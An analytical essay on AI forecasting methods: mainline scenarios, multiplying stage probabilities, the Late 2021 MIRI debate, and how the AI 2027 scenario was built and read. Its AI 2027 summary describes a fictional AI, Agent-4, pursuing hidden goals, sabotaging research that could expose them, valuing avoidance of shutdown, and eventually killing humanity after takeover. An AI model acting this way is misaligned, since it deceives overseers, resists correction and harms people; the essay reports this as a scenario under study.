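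A forecaster who chooses the most likely event at every point may produce a path that is odd in the same way, because it will contain no surprises. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project describes the problem in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. If there is a 3% chance of something very strange each month, the better guess for any given month is that nothing strange will happen. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 52% within two years (1 − 0.97²⁴) and 67% within three. Lifland thinks his own team's scenario, AI 2027, probably should have included more strange events, although any particular one would have been unlikely and would have given critics something to attack.

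The path with eight independent branch points shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The chance that everything goes as expected is 10%, and the chance of exactly two departures is 31%. Two is the most likely number of departures, even though each individual path with two departures is much less likely than the path with none. The forecaster should therefore expect to get two branch points wrong, without being able to say which.

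A forecaster who picks the most likely event at each step can miss the most likely path overall. Suppose leading companies have a 60% chance of racing each other and a 40% chance of coordinating. If they race, three outcomes are equally likely, so each has a 20% chance overall. If they coordinate, one outcome has a 90% chance of following, or 36% overall. A forecaster who picks the race first will end up with a 20% path and miss the 36% one.

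### How much detail to include

Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 30% probability and a slow one 70%. If they treat the fast takeoff as a single path but divide the slow one into five equally likely variants, each variant gets 14%. The fast takeoff is then the most likely path on the list, although the forecaster thinks a slow one is more than twice as likely. If the slow paths specify who leads and how governments react, the fast path has to specify this too, which divides its 30% as well.

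To handle part of this problem, Lifland's team first answered broad questions, such as whether AI systems would end up with goals their developers didn't intend, with what they thought most likely. They then filled in specifics. Lifland recalls on AXRP that they gave the particular goals in their story "maybe 10% or 20%". That is compatible with a high probability that AI systems would end up with unintended goals of some kind.

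Less detailed descriptions can be very probable. In the example with linked branch points, the exact path has a probability of 26%, while a description that fixes only two of the eight branch points has a probability of about 60%. Keeping all eight but allowing a departure at any one of them raises the probability from 26% to 51%, just above the threshold for a dominant mainline. In the even clearer case of the 100-pixel image, nobody could predict the exact image, but there is a better than 95% chance that between 41 and 61 of the pixels will be black.

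So the probability of "the mainline" means little unless we specify what the mainline includes. AI could have a dominant mainline if the description is only that programming and mathematics change well before the manual trades, but not if it also has to cover takeoff, adoption and government policy. A broader description is more likely to be correct, but it may not help anyone decide anything. A sensible forecaster would include the details on which a decision depends and leave the others open.

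### The opposite mistake

Forecasters can also multiply too many probabilities together. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) breaks the arrival of transformative AGI into ten steps and multiplies their probabilities. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that companies have deployed at scale, a much higher bar than doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Each figure below assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

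| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
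| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Most of the individual figures look moderate, but their product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that the low odds are "by construction", because multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. The result is also very sensitive to changes in those probabilities. Their geometric mean is about 58%, and if it were 79%, the result would be about 10%, 25 times as high.

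They defend the framework by pointing out that they kept the steps generic, so that the steps wouldn't depend on a particular algorithm or design, and that they adjusted the probabilities for a world close to transformative AGI. In such a world, they expect people to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but also expect higher risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics.

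Critics doubted that these adjustments went far enough. Better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and better robots may all result from the same underlying progress, in which case success at some of them should considerably raise the odds of the rest. The figure for war is an example of how hard it is to adjust properly. Part of the danger is that an invasion of Taiwan would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. But the figure assumes that the earlier steps on the list have already happened, including a massive expansion of chip production, and much of the new capacity might be outside Taiwan.

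Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. An AI system that learns a job as slowly as a person does could still be transformative if its developer could copy what it had learned to a million other systems. Dropping the requirement for faster learning raises the estimate from 0.4% to 1%. Very efficient algorithms might also make a massive expansion of chip production unnecessary, and dropping both requirements raises the estimate to about 2.2%.

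The list also includes five kinds of event that could knock the world off track, but none that could put it back on track. Suppose three possible events, such as an investment boom or a wartime crash programme, each had a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date. The total probability would rise to about 14.5%, or to about 3% if each event had only a 1% chance. These chances could be lower still, since a world that isn't on track may be decades behind, which no boom could make up. But when an estimate is as low as 0.4%, even small omitted probabilities can add up to more than the estimate itself.

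The estimate is for an event, which can happen in many ways, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if every step is truly necessary. A mainline is a path, which includes all its steps by definition, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. The 10% for a path with eight branch points is therefore sound if the inputs are. It is not the probability that transformative AI will arrive, since many of the other 255 paths may lead there too.

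Yudkowsky, who had also warned about overly detailed stories, called the opposite error the multiple stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his account of how it happens. People multiply probabilities for each stage without assuming that the earlier stages succeeded, or they assume it in principle but adjust far less than they would if they had seen it happen. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look improbable, which tempts motivated sceptics to add more. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80%, for instance, can't give a ten-stage event more than 11%.

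Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's analysis of the stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination might fail, a nomination Trump went on to win. Yudkowsky also criticised jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work.

In his reply, jefftk accepts that all these mistakes are possible but doesn't think they discredit the method. He had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages and saw only one serious route to revival. He did correct a fault in his first version, which had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He adds that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will complete a purchase by multiplying the rates at each stage, and that this works better than guessing the overall rate. Two disputed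 examples are too few to show that the method usually fails. The Silver example is also weak evidence, since events with a low probability sometimes happen.

Leaving a claim whole can make it easy to miss how many separate things have to be true. Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several premises, makes this point in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, though he agrees that the worry about multiple stages is real. As a check, he restated his argument with fewer premises and also in reverse, asking how likely it was that the conclusion was false.

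A forecaster can check a mainline in the same way. They can estimate the probability of the whole path directly, multiply the probabilities of its steps, and add up the probabilities of all the ways events could leave the path. Suppose they get 40% from the direct estimate, 10% from the steps, and 70% for the departures. The departures imply 30% for the path, so at least two of the three estimates are wrong. The forecaster would then have to work out whether the steps are more closely linked than they had assumed, or whether they had forgotten some of the ways the path could fail.

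## Why reason from one concrete future?

The best argument for reasoning from one concrete future is that imagining it in detail can expose conflicts between beliefs that each seem sensible. This works even if that future is very unlikely, which matters because even a forecaster's most likely path may have only a 10% chance of happening.

In early 2022, AI researchers argued about whether to reason from a single future in the comments that closed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The exchange was informal. Several participants weren't sure what the others meant by "mainline", and Christiano called one of his comments "rambling speculation". But the thread covers most of the arguments on both sides.

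### "Not absurd" or expected?

When Vaniver read Yudkowsky, he felt that each statement came from one coherent picture of the world. He complained that other people often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd", meaning that they passed shallow checks but weren't what the speaker expected. For example, the claim that governments could agree to restrict AI training isn't absurd, but a listener can't tell whether the speaker thinks the chance is 60% or 3%.

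Vaniver was thinking of an exchange between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. He felt that Ngo had added optimism to balance Yudkowsky's pessimism instead of saying what he himself expected. Yudkowsky had contrasted the sentences in political history books with those that people produce when they imagine politics handling a problem well. Ngo objected that the history-book style would also have ruled out "and then we survived the cold war", which is what happened.

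Vaniver suggested three explanations. The others might have equally complete pictures but be less interested in showing them. They might really think in a more piecemeal way. Or Yudkowsky's models might be as narrow as everyone else's, and he might be more confident that they apply widely. Ngo pointed out that other people will seem piecemeal to you if they know less than you do, but also if you are overconfident, so you can't tell from the impression alone which is true.

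Vaniver also suspected that training in philosophy encourages people to answer every view under discussion, including views they reject. This helps them notice evidence for a view they had wrongly dismissed. But it makes conversation harder, because Alice may reply to Bob by answering what Carol would have said.

### The case for a distribution

Christiano answered that he has a broad distribution over possible worlds and usually gives probabilities. He thought this let him answer more questions than Yudkowsky, who sometimes declined to answer, saying the future is hard to predict. In Christiano's experience, neat stories that fit everything usually don't work well, and often fail even when people construct them in hindsight.

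Christiano also explained why asking people for their mainlines may not settle an argument. Yudkowsky believes that certain strong regularities hold in nearly all possible futures, so if someone describes a future that breaks one, he will call it improbable. The other person will agree but won't see this as an objection, since every detailed future is improbable. Christiano argued that a mainline doesn't help, because it is itself a spread of worlds that are each unlikely.

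Suppose a scenario has five AI companies agreeing in March to slow down. A critic might find this unlikely because it specifies the number of companies and the month, or because they think competitors in a race never slow down together. Only the second reason is a real disagreement. The critic and the scenario's writer could find out which reason applies by dropping the details and asking how often companies slow down together across all the futures either of them considers plausible.

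Shah made a similar argument before seeing Christiano's reply. When he says "maybe X happens", he means that he gives a non-trivial probability to futures containing X. He doesn't round a 5% probability down to zero to get a single story. He noted that an ideal reasoner would keep a list of hypotheses and do Bayesian updating, which means multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the observed evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

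Suppose a forecaster gives three hypotheses about AI probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Then something happens that was 10% likely under the first, 40% under the second and 50% under the third. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives 5%, 12% and 10%, which rescale to about 19%, 44% and 37%. After one observation, the favourite has become the least likely of the three. A forecaster who had kept only the favourite would know that the event was unlikely under it, but would have no alternative ready.

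Nobody can do this for every possible future, and Shah didn't claim to. He tries to base his probabilities on specific worlds that he finds plausible, thinks some of them through to see which developments go together, and checks his numbers for mistakes. He saw no reason to think a single world would be a better approximation. He accepted that some questions have a mainline answer, such as whether the sidewalk will be wet if it rains, but didn't see why something as complicated as the future should always have one.

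### Beliefs that can't all be true

Nate Soares of MIRI replied that Shah had misunderstood the criticism, which didn't deny that people can think about several scenarios. Soares argued that there are too many possible futures to consider one by one, so people describe them by their properties and then lose track of which properties are incompatible. He compared this to someone who claims to be able to picture a number that is both even and odd. Showing that 14 is even and that 7 is odd doesn't support the claim. The person has to try to name one number that is both, and will then discover that they can't.

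Similarly, a forecaster may imagine one future with very thorough safety testing and another with very rapid progress, yet be unable to describe one with both. Soares thought almost nobody visibly tried to do this for hopeful AGI scenarios. He asked Shah to spell one out in detail the next time he talked to Yudkowsky.

Wentworth's consistency test is a more general version of this argument. The test is to try to find one concrete future in which all of a forecaster's beliefs hold. It comes from mathematical modelling, where a proof is worthless if its assumptions contradict each other. In forecasting, the assumptions are only tendencies, and Wentworth expected the test to reveal problems mostly when the beliefs forced some detail that looked unrealistic. For example, a forecaster who expects both thorough testing and rapid progress might find that both can hold only if reliable tests take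 a few hours, and then ask whether that is plausible.

Wentworth slightly overstated one point. He said that an example that generally matches the expected tendencies shows that a high probability for some of them doesn't imply a low probability for others. But two developments could each have a 50% chance and occur together only 1% of the time. A forecaster could still describe a future with both, and it would pass the test, even though either development would make the other very unlikely.

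Concrete examples are more decisive when they refute something. Another participant, habryka, quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who followed mathematicians' explanations by imagining an object and adding each condition of their theorem to it, so that he might end up with a hairy green ball. If the theorem was false of the ball, he knew the theorem was false. Similarly, one coherent future in which AI research is automated and no company pulls ahead would refute the claim that automation must produce a single leader, however unlikely that future was.

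Vaniver learned this from a mistake. Arrow's impossibility theorem proves that no system for combining ranked votes can meet all of a certain short list of reasonable conditions when there are at least three options. Vaniver didn't believe it, because each condition seemed easy to meet. He changed his mind when he had to write out a complete voting rule that met them all and couldn't.

Shah agreed that the technique was very useful, but said he wouldn't call it "mainline prediction". Wentworth replied that he didn't mean the name to cover the whole technique. He said that tracking a mainline was one way of applying it, and was worth doing mainly because the general technique was so useful.

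Shah also gave an example of how a demand for detail can go wrong. In his earlier conversation with Yudkowsky, he had described an alignment method in which AI systems debate in ordinary language. Yudkowsky wanted more concreteness, so Shah described a very inefficient version instead of the one he would expect in reality. This version was enough to show that the method was technically possible, which was his aim, but it was not a plausible future.

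### Are the errors usually optimistic?

In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Yudkowsky had made the stronger claim that a consistent story about underlying mechanisms will always be less optimistic than a forecast made by freely combining desirable features. Vaniver thought "less optimistic" should be "no more optimistic" but otherwise defended the claim, and his dispute with Shah is the most technical part of the thread.

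Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd. Someone who treats the two properties as independent will multiply 50% by 50% and conclude that 25% of numbers are both, when none are. Shah replied with an example where the same method gives too low a figure. Half of all numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by 4, so multiplying suggests that 12.5% are both, but the correct figure is 25% because every number divisible by 4 is even.

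They each also gave a practical example. Vaniver cited an analysis of plans for growing meat in bioreactors. As he read it, large reactors do better on some criteria and small ones on others, so people who expect rapid improvement on all of them are in effect expecting reactors that are both much larger and much smaller. Shah cited OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota. Researchers had listed abilities it would surely need, including long-range planning, teamwork and coping with hidden information, and thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would have them all. But a standard learning algorithm, with some adjustments to its rewards and training conditions, was enough to produce them together.

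Shah is right about the mathematics. If two properties each have a 50% chance, the chance of both can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Multiplying gives 25%, the midpoint, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Vaniver argued, correctly, that forgetting a constraint can only make a solution look easier to find, but a forecaster who assumes independence can also overlook a link that makes the properties more likely to occur together.

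Shah agreed that errors become systematic when someone searches for a good outcome. Suppose ten plans for making AI safe all depend on the same fact about the world, which has a 10% chance of being true. Treating the plans as independent gives a 65% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but the real chance is at most 10%. Shah said he didn't reason like this. Anyone who tries many combinations of hopeful features and keeps the one that looks best risks a similar error, because that combination is likely to contain conflicts they have missed. A pessimist who searches for the most convincing route to disaster risks being too pessimistic for the same reason.

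### Three ways to represent possible futures

The participants described three ways to think about many futures at once. A forecaster can track a few detailed hypotheses and reweight them as evidence arrives, which Vaniver sometimes does. Christiano's thinking is often more like random sampling. He imagines several futures and starts again with new ones if he notices an inconsistency. The third method is to estimate the probability of each property separately and combine the estimates when necessary.

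A small invented example shows what each method can miss. Progress is fast if a new generation of AI arrives every month and helps to build the next. Testing is long if companies test each generation for six months before using it for anything, including research. The race is close if the top companies are within two months of each other. These are the forecaster's probabilities after careful thought:

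| Progress | Testing | Race | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Short | Close | 30% |
| Slow | Long | One clear leader | 20% |
| Slow | Short | Close | 20% |
| Fast | Short | One clear leader | 10% |
| Slow | Long | Close | 10% |
| Slow | Short | One clear leader | 10% |

The combination of fast progress and long testing doesn't appear because it is impossible. A generation of AI can't help build its successor within a month if nobody is allowed to use it for six months.

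Reasoning from separate properties misses how they depend on each other. Fast progress has a 40% chance overall and long testing has a 30% chance, so multiplying them gives a 12% chance to a future that can't happen. The same method underestimates the chance of fast progress with a close race, giving 24% instead of 30%. Its advantage is speed, because the forecaster can answer a new question without imagining a whole world.

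A forecaster who tracks only the three most likely futures won't imagine the impossible one, but will leave out futures with a combined probability of 30%. This matters most after a surprise, such as one company pulling clearly ahead. Only one of the three futures is then still possible, so the forecaster becomes certain that progress will be slow and testing long. In the full table, fast progress has a 25% chance in that case, and long testing only 50%.

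Drawing samples makes it easier to recover, but the results are noisy. Ten random draws have a 35% chance of containing no future with fast progress and one clear leader. Once the leader has emerged, ten new draws from the futures that remain would miss fast progress only about 6% of the time. People can't really draw futures at random. They use the ones that come to mind, which may be those that make good stories. They also can't work out every sample in full, so they may include an impossible future. Christiano said he relies on intuitions about what is consistent, and refines them only when he occasionally works a future out in detail.

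Most people probably mix these methods. Vaniver compared his usual thinking to playing Go, where he might follow a dozen lines of attack and clearly work out two to four moves in each. The later moves are only implied and may not be consistent.

Shah suggested several ways to make reasoning from properties safer. A forecaster can ask directly whether two properties are compatible, add details to a half-described world to see whether it stops making sense, or look for important questions that are missing. The forecaster can also change the questions so that the answers depend less on each other. For example, how strict safety rules will be in 2030 depends heavily on how advanced AI is by then, so the forecaster could instead ask how strict they will be a year before the crucial period. That depends much less on how advanced AI is in 2030, so the answer can be combined more safely with a separate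 forecast of when that period will come.

### Writing futures down

In 2022 Karnofsky proposed a method for reasoning from a concrete future, which he calls nearcasting. Nearcasting means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. In one nearcast, an imaginary company called Magma believes it could build transformative AI within a year, using methods similar to existing ones, and has some months to prepare before a rival could do the same. Karnofsky then asks what Magma should do.

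Assuming that transformative AI arrives soon settles many open questions. The leading companies, governments and core technology would be roughly the ones we know, so the analyst can discuss actual training methods and institutions. The results also give a starting point for thinking about later dates, since the analyst can ask which parts of the advice would change. But a nearcast's advice is conditional on AI arriving soon, and is not evidence that it will.

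AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, has a vignettes project in which people write plausible histories of the future and others criticise them. One of its aims is to check that abstract views about AI have at least one believable concrete version, which is essentially Wentworth's test. For example, the claim that "technology moves too fast for governments to respond" is harder to accept once somebody has to say which government failed to do what, and when. Having many writers also helps with a weakness of the single mainline, because their stories together will cover possibilities that any one of them would have missed.

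Soares asked for something similar in the 2022 thread: a story of things going well, "full of implausibly concrete details", that belonged to a larger group of plausible futures. Shah offered a document he had written a couple of years earlier about how companies might develop and deploy AI systems. A reader soon objected that the story seemed to depend on a last-minute miracle, because tools for inspecting an AI system might reveal that it was planning to kill people without showing anyone how to fix it. Shah agreed that the document didn't address this, and had already said that it barely discussed the mechanisms where he thought the real disagreement lay. The reader could find the gap quickly because the story was specific, but a gap in one story doesn't show that every hopeful future has it.

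Sometimes it is too early to write such a story. One participant in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* warned against it when someone's views change from day to day, or when ten very different scenarios each seem about 10% likely, since choosing one would be arbitrary. Someone torn between two possibilities could keep two mainlines. Shah added that he relies on concrete examples most when a subject is new to him. He counted on his fingers when he was learning to add, and stopped once he knew how. If he's right, examples should be especially useful for transformative AI, which nobody has experienced.

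### What they still disagreed about

Much of the dispute comes from using "mainline" in different senses. Nobody in these exchanges argued that a forecaster must always consider one path more than 50% likely. Vaniver claimed only that a mainline was worth having on this subject, either as the most heavily weighted hypothesis or as something like a start-up's plan. Shah said that, in the first sense, he had sometimes been describing his mainline and otherwise mostly one of his top ten hypotheses. He also accepted the consistency test.

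They still disagreed about how a limited mind should approximate a full distribution. Vaniver thought that with AI it was better to work out one hypothesis in detail, then another, and accept that some questions would go unanswered. He observed that we can easily predict that the number of apples sold will equal the number bought, but predicting their price is much harder. A forecaster can have a firm mainline by keeping to the easier kind of question, which would explain why Yudkowsky could be so confident about some things and call others unpredictable. Shah preferred to put probabilities on all the important questions and correct the inconsistencies he found. The example above suggests using both methods, since each catches errors that the other makes, but it can't show how to divide time between them.

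They also disagreed about bias. Vaniver thought Yudkowsky believed that nearly everyone is too optimistic by default about whether a hard problem has a solution, and found it reasonable to suspect anyone of this bias. Shah denied having it. The bioreactor and Dota examples can't settle the matter, because each side chose an example that suited it. A fair test would need many past predictions about whether several requirements could be met together, chosen without knowing whether they came true.

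The disagreement that matters most for AI's path is over whether a few strong regularities hold in almost every possible future. If they do, a forecaster can be confident about some features of the path while knowing very little about the rest. Christiano doubted that Yudkowsky had found such regularities, and describing a single future, however carefully, cannot show whether they exist.

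## What did AI 2027 claim, and how was it read?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed, mostly month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people within three years. It is probably the best-known published mainline. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project led the five-person team, which called the story its best guess. But by the time they published it, he already thought that AI would more likely than not take longer than in the story. Many readers still took it as a firm prediction about one year.

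### The story

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. Its AI agents improve steadily through 2025 and 2026, especially at programming, and by early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. China pools its best AI researchers and in February 2027 steals OpenBrain's best model. In March, OpenBrain automates programming completely, and 200,000 copies of its new model quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress. Later models take over the rest of AI research. One of them, Agent-4, has its own goals and sabotages research that might expose them. In October a whistleblower leaks the evidence, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to slow down, with China two months behind. If OpenBrain races on, it has superintelligence by December, but that AI serves Agent-4's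 goals. Robots then build factories that make more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If OpenBrain slows down, it switches to a safer design and people keep control of its AI, though a small group of executives and officials gains enormous power.

AI 2027 takes a position on all six main branch points. In its scenario, AI automates programming first, automated research speeds up progress, and takeoff lasts about a year. Neural networks remain the basis of AI, with new forms of memory and reasoning. AI does most of the economy's work by about 2029, one company has a narrow lead, and no government stops the race before October 2027. AI 2027 also commits to details that few people would forecast separately, such as China having about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026.

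### Why they wrote it

Lifland, one of the authors, explained the motive in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Many people said AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. A concrete story would let others point to the step they disagreed with. He also thought people are more likely to finish a story than an abstract argument, and that a story makes the subject feel more pressing.

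The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next until it reached an ending. It then threw the draft away and started again, many times. The online edition lists about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people among its sources. *AI 2027* argues that writing a complete scenario makes forecasters notice questions they would otherwise miss, and that specific public predictions let everyone check years later who was right.

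The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first because they found it most plausible, then asked what would most likely have to happen instead for people to stay in control. Lifland says they published both endings to show what success might look like and which decisions it would depend on, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

For the second ending, the authors tried for a while to write one in which the world would be safe even if making AI trustworthy took much longer than two or three months. They couldn't find a realistic version, because the competition with China left too little time. In the ending they published, OpenBrain finds a solution within a few months, and the authors agree that its leaders couldn't have been confident that it would work. This is Wentworth's consistency test in practice. The authors learned which of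 the features they wanted conflicted, though their failure doesn't prove that no such future exists.

### Which parts they believed

AI 2027 tried to give the most likely answer to broad questions, such as when AI would take off and how far the government would get involved. Its authors were much less sure of the details, and their confidence also fell as the story went on. Through 2026, they mostly extrapolated existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so small errors in the forecast grow. In the story, AI takes most of 2027 to go from a nearly competent research engineer to better than everyone at everything. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so progress that takes a year in the story could take ten weeks or five years.

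According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". By then a company has automated programming and China has stolen the model. The authors thought it unlikely that, before that stage, governments would intervene seriously or companies would become secure enough to keep China out. After that stage, they expected governments to consider extreme measures.

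The group has run more than 30 versions of a four-hour tabletop exercise that starts from this point, with players taking the roles of the people and organisations involved. Most games end with superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. But the AI follows human intentions in only some games, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a third world war. The exercise shows that informed players find many different endings believable from the same beginning, though its results aren't probabilities.

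The authors were especially unsure about some of the story's most striking parts. In March 2027, OpenBrain's models begin to reason in a form that people can't read. The authors accepted that AI might still be reasoning in mostly honest English when it automates research. People would then notice bad goals much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In the story, the AI values things like knowledge, influence and avoiding shutdown for their own sake, an outcome to which Lifland recalls giving only 10–20%. He puts the chance that an AI with unintended goals would kill everyone below 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He also has no strong view about why the AI waits two years after becoming superintelligent before it attacks.

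These figures limit how probable the whole story could be. If AI 2027 gave the AI's goals a probability of at most 20%, it could not consistently give the whole story more than that. If the goals and the 2027 date were independent, and the date had a probability just under 50%, their joint probability would be 5–10%, before counting the theft, the leak or the biological weapon. AI 2027 tried to get the broad outline right and filled in the rest with specific details, so it was never a dominant mainline, even for its authors.

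### Why it kept the year 2027

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the project began in early 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, announced it on Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Alexander said the scenario kept the earlier year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland likewise says that moving events by a year, or making takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting.

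The other authors had later medians, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that AI would arrive sooner in only about one in five futures. This description, which is very different from a central forecast, appeared in the announcement but not in the title.

The gap between mode and median is clearest in a distribution Kokotajlo gave in early 2026 for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Ord's essay for Forethought, the mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

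Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential term. The current term, which ends in January 2029, had a 28% chance, the next term 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms 24%. The next term was the most likely, even though the most likely single year, 2028, falls in the current one.

### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) traces Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI over several years.

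| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
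| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early figures are rough. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's first two medians from the probabilities he had given for 2040, and the definition of the milestone varied. Kokotajlo's November 2020 forecast, for instance, was for a "point of no return", and Lifland's 2021 forecast was for transformative AI.

Most of the change in the forecasts came before publication, and the later delays were only two to four years. Kokotajlo brought his median forward by about 40 years between 2018 and late 2020, and Lifland brought his forward by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025. Lifland first revised his forecast because he, like other forecasters, had badly underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

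The forecast revisions still mattered because they showed that events were moving more slowly than AI 2027 had described, as Kokotajlo said in November 2025. Part of the change also came from faults in the group's mathematical model. Peter Johnson and a critic who writes as titotal had pointed out problems, and Lifland accepted some of their criticisms. In July 2025 the group moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder later by a year and a half.

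Some time after the January 2026 medians came out, Lifland told AXRP that the release of a new Anthropic model and the revenue growth of the company's programming tool might already have shortened the group's timelines a bit. He was thinking of moving his own AGI median from 2035 to 2034, and said that Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years.

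### What the newspapers got wrong

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. The group replied that the reports contained three kinds of error.

The most important error was comparing an old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's mode had been 2027 and his new median was the end of 2030, so the forecast seemed to have slipped by more than three years. His median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028, and his mode had moved even less, to 2028 or 2029 according to Lifland. The forecast had moved later, but the reports exaggerated how far. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

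Some of the reports had used a third number, the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. That date isn't necessarily the median of the model's forecast, for much the same reason that adding the median length of each step doesn't give the median length of the whole path.

The second error was to treat Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's. The model's website used Lifland's settings by default and labelled them as his, but the group later changed the default to Kokotajlo's. The third was to imply that the authors had ever been confident about 2027. They had stated their uncertainty several times in the scenario, and in November 2025 they added a note near the top explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

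### Did the title invite the mistake?

Ord thinks that AI 2027 offered its date as an illustration and that many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. He expects that when the year passes without incident, some people will dismiss the authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, as discredited. It's hard to blame only journalists for the misreading, because the year is in the title. Readers will naturally take it as a forecast, and most people who hear about a scenario never read its notes.

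Lifland agrees that the name was one reason people focused on the date more than the authors had anticipated. He doesn't think this was all bad. The scenario was meant to show that AI could transform the world very soon, and he believes many readers changed their minds in the right direction. Others fixated on the exact year, or were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median forecast.

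This defence is partly reasonable, because a one-in-five chance of such an upheaval within three years would deserve attention, and a story set in the most likely year is a fair way to present it. But the authors wanted people to judge them on accuracy, and most readers will take the title as a median forecast, which makes it a poor choice. They could easily have added a subtitle giving the probability.

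### Effects on readers

The scenario reached far more people than its authors expected. Lifland says the attention it received was at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the group's next scenario, write that millions of people read AI 2027, including US Vice President JD Vance.

A vivid story can change readers' beliefs without giving them any new evidence. Professional forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment judged a longer story more likely because it included a cause, and AI 2027 includes causes throughout. The theft of the model intensifies the race, and the race gives OpenBrain a reason to ignore its safety team. The experiment used one-sentence descriptions of events, so it doesn't show how much a long scenario shifts anyone's estimate. Still, a reader who finds AI 2027 more convincing than a summary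 of the same claims has reason to ask which details are evidence and which only make the story flow.

Working through a story can also make an outcome seem less likely, as happened when the authors failed to write a safer slowdown. They were testing whether the parts fitted together, while most readers follow a finished story. Readers could do the same test by writing their own. The group offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast and $100 for finding an error. Few of the alternatives people submitted were as good as Lifland had hoped, so AI 2027 remained the one detailed path that many people knew.

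### Effects on events

A forecast about people can change what those people do. An official who reads that China will steal the best American model and stay two months behind may conclude that slowing down is hopeless, as OpenBrain's executives argue in the story. The forecast would then help cause the race it predicted. But the official might instead respond by insisting on better security, which could prevent the theft and make the forecast wrong.

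AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is not a "recommendation or exhortation", but it was also meant to start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future. These aims conflict, because the more the scenario helps people steer towards that future, the less accurate its race ending should become. This also makes the forecast harder to grade, since nobody can observe what would have happened if it had never been published.

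The slowdown ending partly answers the worry that the scenario could be self-fulfilling, because it presents the race as a decision a committee could make differently. But AI 2027 treats the race as more likely, explicitly declines to recommend the slowdown as a plan, and leaves recommendations for later work.

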